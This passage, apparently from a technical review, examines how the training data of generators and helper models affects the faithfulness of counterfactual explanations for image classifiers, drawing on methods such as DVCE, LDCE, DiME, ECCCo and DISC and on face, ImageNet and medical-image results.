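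Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that DiVE detects bias better than Progressive Exaggeration, even though DiVE's generator never saw the biased data. That holds for added smiles (0.22 against 0.12), but the two score almost the same for removed smiles, and they are completely different explainers, not one explainer trained on different data. The result is good evidence that a generator can reveal some of the bias without having seen the biased data, but weak evidence that it does better that way.

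### The case for using the same data

An explainer can show only features that its generator can draw, and training the generator on the classifier's images at least gives it a chance to learn them. In 2025, Bender and colleagues added a tag resembling a copyright mark to the bottom right corner of CelebA photographs, mostly ones with smiles. A classifier trained on these photographs can learn to rely on the tag, and a generator trained on them can learn to add and remove it. A generator trained on ordinary portraits would have no examples of the tag to learn from.

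Many real shortcuts are like this. A mark from one hospital's scanner is meaningless outside that hospital, so a general generator probably never learned to draw it. The classifier's own training images are an obvious place to look for problems that nobody has thought of.

Having the images doesn't guarantee that the generator learns the feature. An autoencoder that struggles with whole faces could easily blur a small tag away. The generator's training set may also leave out some of the data the classifier learned from. Bender and colleagues made their smile classifier by fine-tuning publicly available weights on CelebA. Such a network can still rely on features it learned in its earlier training, and a generator trained only on CelebA may be unable to show them.

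### When the generator learns the same shortcut

The argument against generators trained on the classifier's own data is that they can learn the same false links as the classifier. Rodríguez and colleagues say that a generator trained on biased data could be expected to produce biased counterfactuals. If everyone who smiles in the training photographs wears make-up, the generator may add make-up to every smile. The picture then shows both changes, and a viewer can't tell from it which one the classifier responded to.

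Suppose, as in the worked example, that smiling (s) and make-up (c) always rise together in the training photographs. A generator that has learned this perfectly can only change faces in the direction (1, 1). One classifier uses only smiles, with the logit 3s − 2, and another uses only make-up, with the logit 3c − 2. Their gradients, (3, 0) and (0, 3), are perpendicular, but the generator's filter J Jᵀ turns both into (3, 3). The explainer therefore returns the same picture for both classifiers, with s and c at two-thirds.

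A few exceptions in the data don't help much. Suppose the generator can also raise smiles while lowering make-up, but only a tenth as strongly, so that J has a second column (0.1, −0.1). The filtered gradients are now (3.03, 2.97) and (2.97, 3.03), a difference too small to see in a photograph. A generator that varied smiles and make-up separately would return the original gradients, which would make the two classifiers easy to tell apart.

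Bender and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of entanglement in a blond-hair classifier. In CelebA, blond hair is correlated with being female, wearing heavy make-up and being rated attractive. Explainers that move every picture in a single direction, such as TIME, can change hair colour and gender at once. Some of the change in gender may be faithful, since the classifier had partly learned to use gender, but the viewer can't tell how much.

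The paper's own explainer, DiDAE, splits the latent space into separate directions and moves along one at a time, staying within the range of real examples. This avoids the problem in the calculation above, because the explainer moves along the weak direction directly instead of relying on the gradient to select it. It still needs a generator trained on enough exceptions to the link in the data, such as blond men. Without any, it would have no separate direction to find.

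Choosing the training images carefully can also prevent a network from learning a false correlation. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) acknowledges that image generators reproduce such correlations. For medical images, it trains the network that steers shortcut edits only on images of patients who have the disease. Since every image shows the disease, that network can't learn to associate the shortcut with it. The method also limits each edit to a small region to prevent changes elsewhere.

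Training the explainer on outside data is a less reliable fix, because other datasets have their own correlations. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that a diffusion model controlled only by a text prompt tends to fall back on biases from its training data, so even minor edits can cause unrelated changes. Make-up is probably more common on women than on men in CelebA, FFHQ and the web-scale data. An outside generator is more likely to separate features that are correlated only in the classifier's dataset, but then it may not have learned the shortcut feature at all, as with the copyright tag.

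The most useful generator for finding a shortcut would therefore be one trained on images where the shortcut feature appears but isn't correlated with the label. DiVE's autoencoder roughly met this condition in the bias test, because it was trained on images of men and women, both smiling and not smiling. However, someone has to suspect a shortcut before they can balance the data for it.

### The experiment that is missing

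No study seems to have varied only the generator's training data and measured faithfulness against a known truth, though several come close. The Synbols test changes the autoencoder's training data, but scores the results by disagreement with an oracle. The bias test uses a planted bias, but compares different explainers. It also leaves out the most informative combination, a generator trained on biased data with an unbiased classifier. If the counterfactuals changed gender with that combination, the change would come from the generator.

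*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses counterfactuals to check whether a diagnostic model relies on biased signals in its training data. The counterfactuals revealed shortcuts that ordinary accuracy scores miss when there is no unbiased test set. Adding counterfactuals with a flipped view to the biased training data reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut. This is good evidence that counterfactuals can detect a shortcut that the auditor already suspects and can ask the generator to draw. Searching for unknown shortcuts is harder. The analysis also tests the classifier rather than the effect of the generator's training data.

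The pieces for a proper test already exist. Bender and colleagues' 2025 paper has the tagged faces, as well as tissue images in which the diagnosis is falsely linked to the hospital. Someone could train one classifier that relies on the tag and another that ignores it, then explain both with the same type of generator trained in three ways. If the arguments above are right, the results should look roughly like this:

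| Generator's training faces | Classifier relies on the tag | Classifier ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own, with tags mostly on smiles | Tag changes with the smile | Tag changes with the smile |
| The same faces, with tags at random | Tag changes | Tag rarely changes |
| Other faces, without tags | Tag never changes | Tag never changes |

In this test, the own-data generator would make both classifiers look at fault, while the outside generator would make neither look that way. The two generators might still have nearly identical flip rates, as long as a bigger smile could also change the decision.

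## How can a generator trained on other data misrepresent the classifier?

The best-documented case of another model shaping a counterfactual involves a helper classifier rather than a generator. DVCE, which explains ImageNet classifiers, edits images using the gradients of both the target classifier and a second, robust classifier. Farid and colleagues found that the target had surprisingly little influence on the resulting images, and they designed LDCE to avoid this. But LDCE uses its generator to choose which parts of the target's gradient to keep, so a milder form of the same criticism applies to it.

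### DVCE's helper classifier

Augustin and colleagues added the robust classifier because the target classifier's own gradient produced almost no visible change. They tried to turn a ladybird into a weevil using only the gradient of a Swin transformer, an image classifier not trained to resist adversarial attacks. The transformer then classified the image as a weevil with 99% confidence, but the picture had hardly changed.

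DVCE therefore starts from the robust classifier's gradient, w, and bends it towards the target classifier's gradient, v. It allows any direction within 30° of v. If w is already that close, DVCE uses w as it is. If not, it uses the closest allowed direction:

u = cos 30° · v̂ + sin 30° · ŵ

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and ŵ is the part of w perpendicular to v, also scaled to length 1. Augustin and colleagues call this a cone projection, because the directions within 30° of v form a cone. A small enough step along u always raises the target's score for the new class, since u is less than 90° from v, but the step may not raise the robust classifier's score. They therefore regard the robust classifier as a way to clean up the target's gradient.

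Farid and colleagues found v and w more than 60° apart in about 98% of the cases they measured, so DVCE almost always uses u. The target's gradient contributes more to u than the helper does, because u has a component of 0.87 (cos 30°) along v and 0.5 (sin 30°) along ŵ. But the diffusion model removes noise, and most of v looks like noise, so most of v's contribution is not visible in the picture. Suppose 1% of v's contribution remains and all of ŵ's does. The picture then moves by 0.0087 along the target's gradient and by 0.5 along the helper's part, so the visible change points 89° away from v. A direction within 30° of the target's gradient can therefore give almost the same picture as the helper would give alone.

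Farid and colleagues checked this by running DVCE with the robust classifier but without the target classifier. The pictures looked much the same as those made with both. They conclude that DVCE's changes cannot be attributed solely to the target classifier. However, they compared only a few example pictures and did not measure the similarity.

A test in the original DVCE paper fits this account. Augustin and colleagues tried cones from 1° to 50° wide. At 15° or less, the pictures often showed no features of the new class, while at 30° and above every picture did. Widening the cone from 15° to 30° nearly doubles the helper's share of u, from 0.26 to 0.5. They chose 30° and went no wider because they wanted to explain the target rather than the helper, but at that width the helper was probably already supplying most of what people could see.

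Augustin and colleagues paired three targets with three robust helpers on two photographs. Replacing the helper changed the picture about as much as changing the random seed did, which suggests that the helper does not determine the picture. The evidence is limited because all the helpers had gone through the same kind of robust fine-tuning for ImageNet, so their gradients may have been alike.

Their discussion of shortcuts is more convincing. When the robust classifier was the target, turning a picture into a Granny Smith apple added text, because that classifier had learned to associate text with the class. When the robust classifier was the helper, no text appeared in the explanations of the Swin transformer or of ConvNeXt, another ordinary classifier. So the target can keep at least some of the helper's features out of the picture. The formula doesn't guarantee this, since it keeps whatever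 part of w is perpendicular to v.

When a shortcut does appear, it is harder to tell which classifier relies on it. DVCE added flowers when it turned a picture into a bee, and tiger faces when it turned one into a "tiger cat". The training photographs make both shortcuts plausible, because many bee pictures contain flowers much larger than the bee, and the "tiger cat" class contains actual tigers. But the robust classifier learned from the same photographs, so we can't tell from the added flowers whether ConvNeXt relies on flowers or only the robust classifier does.

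DVCE's user study doesn't resolve this either, because its pictures explained the robust classifier directly, without cone projection. Twenty machine-learning researchers found meaningful features of the new class in 62.0% of those pictures. *Back to the Feature* (2025), a paper on explaining video classifiers, raises the same objection to edits that depend on both the target and a robust auxiliary model.

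### Is filtering also a kind of influence?

LDCE has no helper classifier, but its filter sets patches of the target classifier's gradient to zero where they conflict with the generator. Farid and colleagues argue that because the filter replaces these patches with zeros, only the target and the generator's unprompted denoising directly influence the counterfactual. This is an improvement on DVCE, which adds part of another classifier's gradient at every step.

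But a generator can still misrepresent the classifier through the counterfactuals it leaves out, just as an editor who adds nothing to an interview can mislead readers by cutting every answer she disagrees with.

Suppose a smile classifier relies mostly on a copyright tag in the corner of the image. Its gradient has length 9 in the tag's patch and length 1 in the mouth's patch. Stable Diffusion's representation of "a smiling person" has nothing to do with tags, so the filter will usually remove the tag's patch. LDCE then rescales the remaining gradient to the original length, which makes the push on the mouth about nine times as strong as it would have been without the filter. If a big enough smile can flip the decision, the counterfactual shows a smile. It then leaves out the feature that mattered most to the classifier, even though all of the gradient came from the target classifier, as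 the defence requires.

(Some unrelated patches pass the filter by chance, so the tag might fade a little.)

Farid and colleagues ran LDCE on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with and without the filter. The filtered version below uses the ImageNet generator.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 98.4% | 83.1% |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.70 | 14.03 |
| sFID (lower is better) | 27.10 | 19.25 |
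| Total pixel change | 12,337 | 12,375 |

The filter made the pictures much more realistic without making the changes smaller. It also left about 1,500 more photographs without a valid counterfactual. For some of them, the only changes that flipped the classifier were probably adversarial, and the filter is meant to remove those. For others, the classifier may have responded to something that the generator doesn't associate with the class, and an auditor would most want to see those cases. The flip rate can't distinguish between the two groups.

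The filter's effect with an outside generator is less clear because there is only one unfiltered run. With Stable Diffusion, LDCE had an FID of 21.0 with the filter, hardly better than 21.70 without it.

In LDCE, the generator both supplies the standard for the filter and redraws the picture, so an outside generator that represents a class unusually would affect the result twice. *FiRe* (2026), which introduces a newer explainer, places LDCE with TIME among the methods that rely on conditioning or supervision beyond the target classifier. That grouping seems fair, although LDCE relies on such additions much less than TIME does.

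### Are the discarded changes noise?

Farid and colleagues assume that gradients that disagree with the generator are likely to produce meaningless changes. This assumption touches on an older dispute about why adversarial attacks work. On one view, an attack finds the nearest accidental irregularity in a network's output. On another, networks learn patterns that are too faint or too fine for people to notice but that help predict the label, even on new photographs, and an attack changes those patterns. If the second view is right, an explainer that removes every adversarial change makes the classifier seem to rely more on patterns people can notice than it does.

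In their 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues lean towards the accidental view and measure how often it applies. They train a copy of the classifier from different random weights to imitate the original, then check whether each successful counterfactual also flips the copy's prediction. In their 2026 paper, they say the test separates robust structural features from "weight-specific noise". The table shows the 2025 results for two older explainers that use diffusion models.

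| Classifier | DiME: flip rate | DiME: flips that also work on the copy | ACE: flip rate | ACE: flips that also work on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 100.0% | 91.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Blond hair | 92.0% | 64.1% | 51.0% | 80.4% |
| Smile, with a planted copyright tag | 88.5% | 12.4% | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| Tumours in tissue images | 93.0% | 44.6% | 56.5% | 29.2% |

DiME flipped nearly nine in ten decisions of the classifier with the planted tag, but only about one in eight of those flips worked on the copy. The rest seem to have depended on quirks of the original classifier's weights. This supports the accidental view for a large share of flips and shows that a diffusion model doesn't remove all such flips, though it does help. When Bender and colleagues removed the diffusion model from their own explainer in a test on synthetic pictures of squares, the share of flips that worked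 on the copy fell from 96.1% to 41.4%.

The tissue images show that a counterfactual can flip the classifier's prediction without changing the feature the classifier mainly uses. In the training data, all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another, so the classifier could use either the tissue or the hospital's style of image. Bender and colleagues worked out how often one of these features dominated the classifier and compared that with how often the counterfactuals changed that feature. DiME's counterfactuals had a flip rate of 93.0% but changed the dominant feature at only 2.1% of the expected rate, so a viewer would learn almost nothing from them about what the classifier mainly used.

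The copy test has limits as evidence. If the original and the copy both learned the same invisible pattern, a change to that pattern would flip both networks' decisions, and the change would count as robust. A quirk that the copy doesn't share is still part of how the original behaves, and it can affect patients if a hospital uses the original.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A doctor asking what in an X-ray led to the label "pneumonia" can probably ignore a bump that only a deliberate search would find. An engineer checking whether compression or a new scanner could change the label has to consider it, because those also make faint changes throughout the picture.

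The same test could show what LDCE's filter removes. Researchers could try the counterfactuals that only the unfiltered version finds on a retrained copy of the ImageNet classifier. If most failed, the filter would mainly be removing accidents of one training run. If most worked, it would be removing something that networks reliably learn from ImageNet, whether or not people can see it.

### Associations from the generator's own data

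A generator can also add changes that the classifier had no part in. In LDCE, these come from the unprompted denoising, since the prompt never adds anything to the picture. At each step, the denoising network in effect estimates the average of all the clean pictures that could be hidden under the noise. Suppose the noise has wiped out the colour of a woman's lips, and that 60% of similar smiling faces in the generator's training data wear lipstick, compared with 40% of unsmiling ones. As the classifier's gradient turns up the corners of her mouth, the estimate shifts towards the smiling faces and the lips become slightly redder, even though nothing in the gradient pointed towards red lips. The next step starts from the redder picture, so the change can grow, although the penalty on distance from the original works against it.

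Farid and colleagues warn that social biases in a general-purpose generator may appear in the counterfactuals and make the explanations misleading. Suppose a generator has learned from the web to associate attractiveness with lighter skin. It might lighten the skin in every counterfactual for an attractiveness classifier, which would make the classifier look racially biased even if it wasn't. Conversely, the owner of a biased classifier could blame the generator, and no one could refute this from the picture alone.

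Explainers differ in how much they add or leave out, and several can be compared because they have explained the same smile and age classifier on CelebA-HQ. The table gives the average number of the 40 face attributes that changed, from results listed by Sobieski and Biecek and by Farid and colleagues.

| Explainer | Generator's training data | Attributes changed: smile | Attributes changed: age |
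|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Own | 1.56 | 1.53 |
| DiME | Own | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| LDCE-txt | Web-scale | 2.44 | 2.12 |
| TIME | Web-scale, plus tokens from own data | 2.97 | 4.19 |
| GCD | FFHQ | 2.84 | 4.51 |

The classifier is the same in every row, so it can't account for the differences. For age, either GCD and TIME add changes that aren't needed to flip the classifier's prediction, or the other explainers leave out changes that affect it. The outside data is probably not the main reason, since LDCE-txt changes about as many attributes as DiME. A likelier reason is that GCD and TIME don't use the classifier's gradient.

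Alipour and colleagues, however, present the joint changes in their own pictures as a sign that the method can "sample from a more realistic distribution". Real facial attributes are correlated, so changing exactly one may produce an unlikely face.

A critic would call this confounding. Suppose an attractiveness classifier responds to blond hair and ignores make-up. The explainer adds make-up to 100 faces without it that the classifier labels "not attractive", and in 30 of them the hair also turns blond. If the classifier relabels 20 of those 30 as "attractive", the sufficiency score for make-up is 0.2 instead of the correct 0.

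The claim of realism also conflicts with the scores' assumption that attributes are independent. If make-up and hair colour were independent, adding make-up to a face realistically would not make it blonder. Scores that allowed for dependence would need a model of which attributes affect which others, and the paper leaves that to future work.

Under such a model, some attributes could change together and others could not. The scores are supposed to describe what happens when someone sets one attribute and only its consequences follow. Ageing turns hair grey, so an older version of a face should probably have greyer hair. Make-up doesn't change hair colour, even if it often appears with a particular hair colour in photographs. But the explainer learns which latent codes match a requested attribute, so its edits can change attributes that merely tend to occur with the requested one, as well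 as those it causes.

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, also count respecting feature correlations as a strength. Their explainer builds the classifier into the diffusion model, so it needs no separate noise-robust classifier, and it lets people switch named concepts on and off. Respecting correlations helps show what a person would probably look like with one attribute changed, but not which attribute the classifier used. And if the generator learned from outside data, those correlations may not hold for the people the classifier will be used on.

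An explainer can avoid much of this problem by changing correlated features in separate pictures. For a blond-hair classifier, the explainer that Bender and colleagues introduced in 2025 produced some counterfactuals with darker hair and others with altered male or female features, such as an added beard. If adding a beard flips the decision while the hair stays blond, the classifier must be using more than hair colour.

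Another way to avoid a generator's biases is not to draw a picture at all. Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, object that generators bring inherited biases, visual artefacts and failures such as missing objects. They explain classifiers that decide whether a photograph is private. Their method, DeX, gets a written description of the photograph from a vision-language model and breaks it into tags, such as "woman" or "license". It then subtracts a tag from the image's embedding, a list of numbers that represents pictures and text in the same space:

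x′ = x − e

Here x is the embedding of the photograph and e is the direction that represents the tag. If the classifier's label changes, the tag is the explanation.

This removes the generator, but the embedding model has associations of its own. When Baia and Cavallaro subtracted "baby" from a photograph, its similarity to "one year old" also fell. Subtracting "nurse" could also remove some of "woman", and the explanation would then attribute an effect of gender to the job. DeX also needs a classifier that takes these embeddings as input, so it can't explain one that works directly on pixels.

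### Subjects the generator doesn't know

A generator trained on other data may be unable to produce the image features the classifier uses. Even on ordinary photographs, Farid and colleagues found that LDCE-txt sometimes blurred images or distorted faces and bodies, especially when an image contained several objects. They attribute this mostly to the generator. Such errors are easy to spot in a face, but on an X-ray they might look like medical findings.

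Neither Farid and colleagues nor Sobieski and Biecek tested an outside generator on medical images, but the way these explainers work suggests some likely problems.

One way is for the noise to erase a small lesion before the classifier's gradient has any effect. A generator that has seen few lesions would then fill the gap with ordinary lung tissue. The classifier's output would change to "healthy", and this would count as a successful flip, although the gradient contributed nothing. Turning a healthy lung into a diseased one would be harder, because the generator would have to draw something it had hardly ever seen. A much higher flip rate in one direction than in the other would be a warning sign.

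Sobieski and Biecek flipped fewer decisions about lung lesions than about lung opacity, possibly because small features are difficult even for a matching generator. An opacity can cover a large area, while a lesion may be a small spot that is easily lost when a whole X-ray is compressed into 512 numbers. The classifier may also just have been harder to flip on lesions.

Large changes of shape cause a different problem. *Back to the Feature* points out that an explainer which starts from a partly noised picture works mainly in the stages of denoising that form local texture, after the overall structure is fixed. This keeps the counterfactual close to the original but makes large structural changes difficult. Explaining a classifier that recognises an enlarged heart requires such a change. The explainer might instead find a change of texture that flips the decision, and people would wrongly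 conclude that the classifier relied on texture. A generator trained on X-rays from the right hospital would have the same limitation.

A high flip rate on an unfamiliar subject is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. When Sobieski and Biecek used their face generator to explain an ImageNet classifier, they had to shrink the pictures to 128 × 128 pixels for the generator and enlarge the results to 256 × 256. Resizing blurs a picture, and they don't report how many decisions resizing alone flips. The COUT scores were only 0.15 to 0.18, so the flips needed changes spread over much of the picture.

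Medical studies that use a generator from one hospital to explain a classifier from another, and ask doctors how they interpret the results, are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2021), which used an autoencoder to make counterfactual chest X-rays. In its reader study, people looked at the same cases with traditional explanations and with these counterfactuals. The study doesn't compare autoencoders trained on different data, but one reader's comments show how easily people attribute everything in the picture to the classifier.

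This reader found the counterfactuals more intuitive. For every condition except pneumothorax, where air collects between the lung and the chest wall, they increased the reader's confidence that the classifier used the same features as a radiologist would. In some cases the classifier correctly predicted a mass but seemed to miss large masses in the picture. In many others it seemed to rely on the edges of an abnormality, or on everything except the abnormality, such as the opposite lung. The reader suggested that the classifier might interpret images differently.

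That may be true, but a limited autoencoder could produce the same pictures. If few of its training X-rays showed large masses, it might be unable to remove one and could only soften its edges or change tissue elsewhere, even though the classifier might be responding to the whole mass.

The comment about pneumothorax also has more than one explanation. A pneumothorax often appears as a thin line at the edge of the lung, which an autoencoder can easily blur away. The classifier may instead have been using something else, such as the drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. A blurry autoencoder would also hide a thin drain, so the picture would look unconvincing in both cases.

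The reader's greater confidence about the other conditions should be treated with the same caution, because an autoencoder that has learned what lungs and hearts normally look like will tend to change an X-ray in places that make sense to a radiologist, even if the classifier relies on something else.

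## Can the classifier itself replace the generator?

An autoencoder that makes every X-ray look realistic will do so whether the classifier is good or bad. Altmeyer and colleagues raise this objection against any separate generative model, which they call a surrogate. They argue that the surrogate learns what is realistic in place of the classifier. If a classifier has learned only a blurry shape for "7" and the surrogate has learned proper 7s, the user sees a proper 7 and credits the classifier with it. By their argument, a generator trained on the classifier's own data is no better than one trained on outside data.

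Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, also object to explaining one black box with another. In an example from their experiments, a GAN trained to turn healthy brain scans into diseased ones produced images that were much more alike than the original scans, so it seems to have learned a single transformation and applied it to every scan.

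The obvious remedy is to get the realism from the classifier.

### Using the logits as a guide to realism

Altmeyer and colleagues' explainer is called ECCCo, short for Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals. It searches the pixels directly and minimises:

L(f(x′), y′) + λ₁ · d(x, x′) + λ₂ · E(x′) + λ₃ · Ω(x′)

The first two terms are the classification loss and the distance. E, the energy, is minus the logit of the target class, so lowering it makes the picture more typical of that class under the classifier. Ω penalises uncertain predictions.

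An early version of ECCCo instead penalised the distance from images sampled from the classifier by Langevin dynamics (the noisy climb up the logit described earlier). Altmeyer and colleagues dropped that version because it was slow and struggled to produce plausible results. The final method uses the samples only to score faithfulness.

The uncertainty penalty uses conformal prediction, which turns a network's probabilities into a set of labels it can't rule out. For each image in a held-out, labelled calibration set, the method computes one minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Suppose 90% of these scores are below 0.7. At an error rate of 10%, the set for a new image then contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. An image with probabilities of 0.5 for "7" and 0.4 for "9" gets both labels, and Ω pushes the search towards an image that gets only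 one. (ECCCo uses a smoothed version so that it can compute gradients.)

The full method therefore needs data, which would be a problem for an auditor who has only the classifier, but the conformal term makes little difference. Altmeyer and colleagues tested ECCCo on eight datasets: three synthetic ones, three tabular ones on housing or credit, and two sets of small images. The table shows their results on California house prices for an ensemble of ordinary networks and an ensemble of joint energy-based models, which learn to both model the data and classify it. Lower scores are better.

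| Explainer | Ordinary: unfaithfulness | Ordinary: implausibility | Joint: unfaithfulness | Joint: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Latent search with a VAE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo without the conformal term | 3.70 | 1.94 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo without the energy term | 4.03 | 1.12 | 1.70 | 0.99 |

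ECCCo loses nearly all of its advantage without the energy term, but removing the conformal term changes almost nothing. The 2023 paper nevertheless credits it with an important role, while Altmeyer and colleagues omit it in their 2026 paper. An auditor without calibration data can also omit the conformal term, though choosing the weights may still require a few examples.

The table only partly supports the argument against surrogates. By Altmeyer and colleagues' own measure, the VAE's counterfactuals were slightly more faithful than those from a search with no generative model, and for the joint models they were as faithful as ECCCo's. ECCCo was clearly more faithful only for the ordinary networks, where its counterfactuals were also the least plausible. The argument predicts this for classifiers that have learned the data badly, but the results suggest that using a surrogate makes explanations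 little less faithful when the classifier has learned the data well.

The evidence from images is weaker. On MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, the methods barely differed in unfaithfulness for a simple network, ranging from 0.243 (ECCCo) to 0.248 (the VAE). ECCCo's digits scored 0.420 for implausibility, worse than the VAE's 0.301 and the plain pixel search's 0.344. ECCCo also changed the pixels more than three times as much as the plain search. A variant called ECCCo+ reduced implausibility to 0.306 by searching only the main directions in which the digits vary, but finding those directions requires data.

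Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo gives plausible counterfactuals if and only if the classifier has learned plausible explanations. The MNIST results don't fit this well. For a joint energy-based model, which had learned to generate digits, ECCCo's implausibility was 0.46, compared with 0.35 for the plain search.

ECCCo did flip decisions more reliably. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, it flipped 99% of a simple network's decisions, compared with 42% for the plain search and 15% for the VAE.

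### What the energy term adds

A little algebra shows why the energy may be a poor guide to realism:

logit of y′ = log p(y′ | x′) + log Σ exp(logits)

The first term on the right is the classification loss with its sign reversed, which ECCCo's objective already contains, so only the second term is new. Up to a constant, it equals log p_θ(x′), the log-likelihood the classifier assigns to the image regardless of class. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses the same split to explain how one network can both classify and generate.

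But ordinary training doesn't constrain that second term, because predictions depend only on the differences between logits. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) used this fact to criticize explanations based on logit gradients.

The smile classifier from the worked example has logits of 2s + c − 2 for "smile" and 0 for "no smile", so the energy term pushes a face in the direction (2, 1, 0), towards more smile and more make-up. Subtracting c from both logits gives 2s − 2 and −c. Every probability stays the same, but the energy term now pushes in the direction (2, 0, 0), which leaves out make-up. Adding g to both of the original logits would make the energy term push for glasses too, although they play no part in any decision. The classification loss still depends on make-up, but its push fades as the classifier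 grows confident, while the energy term's doesn't. So a classifier's logits can cause omissions and additions much as an outside generator can.

In real networks, logit gradients tend to look meaningful even though nothing in training requires it. Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that training happens to bring the network's implicit model of each class close to the real data. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, improving this match made the gradients more informative, and worsening it made them less so.

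Training a network to model the data determines the free term but usually makes the network less accurate. In Srinivas and Fleuret's main experiment, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%, although other settings did better. Altmeyer and colleagues' joint model reached 84% on MNIST and 62% on Fashion MNIST, while ordinary networks reached 95% and 82%. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) still treats the gap between classification, robustness and generation as an open problem. An auditor also has to explain an existing classifier, which probably had ordinary training.

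### Drawing with an untrained network

Thiagarajan and colleagues designed DISC for someone who has only the classifier. It is a deep model inversion method, which means it works backwards from a classifier to images.

DISC generates its pictures with one of two kinds of untrained network. The first is a deep image prior, a convolutional network that starts with random weights and a fixed noise input. The explainer adjusts the weights until the network outputs the desired picture. The network's structure makes smooth shapes and repeated textures easier to produce than static, so it favours natural-looking pictures without being trained on any. The second kind takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour.

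A plain deep image prior isn't enough to prevent adversarial changes. Narayanaswamy, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2020) found in *Using Deep Image Priors to Generate Counterfactual Explanations* that it often made invisible changes to irrelevant parts of the picture. The prior has so many adjustable weights that it can reproduce almost anything, including images unlike the data. Farid and colleagues had much the same problem with a strong autoencoder.

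DISC therefore minimises a sum of three terms:

λ₁ · Σ d(Ψ_l(x′), Ψ_l(x)) + λ₂ · L_mc(x′) + λ₃ · L(f(x′), y′)

Here Ψ_l is the output of the classifier's layer l, so the first term keeps the counterfactual close to the original as the classifier represents it. The last term is the classification loss. The middle term, L_mc, checks consistency with the data. In its better version, a second network predicts the size of the classifier's error from the classifier's internal features. A high predicted error suggests an unfamiliar kind of image, so the search avoids it. DISC also starts by adjusting only some layers of the network that draws the image, then adjusts more of them as it relaxes the first term. This allows larger changes while keeping the image coherent.

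Thiagarajan and colleagues tested DISC on CelebA faces and skin lesions, at 96 × 96 pixels. They turned 5,000 unsmiling faces into smiling ones and 800 melanomas into harmless moles. To judge the results, they trained a new classifier on real images of the original class and counterfactuals of the target class. They then measured how much less accurate it was than the original classifier on real test images. They also measured the area of the box that encloses all the visible changes.

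| How DISC draws and checks the picture | Area changed, faces | Accuracy lost, faces | Accuracy lost, skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple smoothness rule, no error predictor | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Deep image prior, no error predictor | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Coordinate network, no error predictor | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Deep image prior with error predictor | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Coordinate network with error predictor | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

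With the error predictor, the changes were concentrated around the mouth and cheeks, and a classifier trained only on counterfactuals to detect smiling was nearly as accurate as the original. This is good evidence that the smiles resemble real ones, but weaker evidence that the images look realistic, since Thiagarajan and colleagues report no FID and compare their method only with other forms of model inversion.

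The gain comes almost entirely from the error predictor, which an ordinary trained classifier lacks. Thiagarajan and colleagues also tried a classifier built to measure its own uncertainty, but on faces this worked about as badly as using no consistency term. A user who receives only an ordinary classifier can therefore expect results like those in the rows without a predictor, where the accuracy loss on faces is about three times that in the best row.

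The consistency term can also add changes that aren't needed to flip the decision. When part of a photograph was missing, DISC filled in the gap while changing the class. Thiagarajan and colleagues count this as a more faithful explanation, but the version without the term flipped the decision without filling the gap. A user who saw the gap filled could wrongly conclude that the decision depended on the missing part.

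### Halfway positions

Some newer methods use the classifier to determine what to change and rely on outside help only to produce the image. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) works with the features that the classifier computes just before its final layer. The boundary between two classes is flat in that feature space, so the method treats it as a mirror. It moves the photograph's features straight towards their reflection and stops just past the boundary.

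This determines the target features without a generator, but those features still have to be turned into pixels. Chowdhury and colleagues train a decoder to do that, using real images and a GAN-style loss, so the process still relies on a surrogate, though for a smaller task. The decoder can still exploit its training objective. When they rewarded it for staying close to the original image, it began to hide invisible noise in its output, and they had to use a different reward.

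Kelly and colleagues use no generative model and no gradients. Their method takes a scan that the classifier labels healthy and finds the most similar scan labelled diseased. A tool called ReX then masks parts of the diseased scan in many combinations to find a smallest set of pixels that keeps the label. The method shifts the brightness of a small rectangle in the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels until the label flips. If that fails, it tries a larger rectangle.

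On 560 brain scans, the best version of Kelly and colleagues' method flipped 85% of decisions within a fairly tight limit on visible change. A GAN and a diffusion model also flipped many, but with much larger changes. The comparison favours Kelly and colleagues' method because it stops at the first flip it finds. The method also keeps only the brightness values and discards their arrangement, so it can show that a bright patch is enough for the classifier to predict "tumour", but not whether the classifier uses a tumour's shape.

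The procedure still needs images. Kelly and colleagues took theirs from the classifier's training set, but the procedure doesn't seem to require that. An auditor with API access could presumably use scans from another hospital, as long as the classifier labelled enough of them diseased.

### Unreadable, but true?

The main practical objection to this approach is that what an ordinary classifier has learned about a class may mean nothing to a person. If ECCCo turns a 9 into a grey smudge that the network classifies as a 7, the user learns very little about why the network classified the original image as a 9.

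Altmeyer and colleagues would reply that the smudge is informative because it shows that the network will classify a smudge as a 7. A surrogate would have hidden this by producing a clean-looking digit. Knowing it is useful to someone deciding whether to trust the network.

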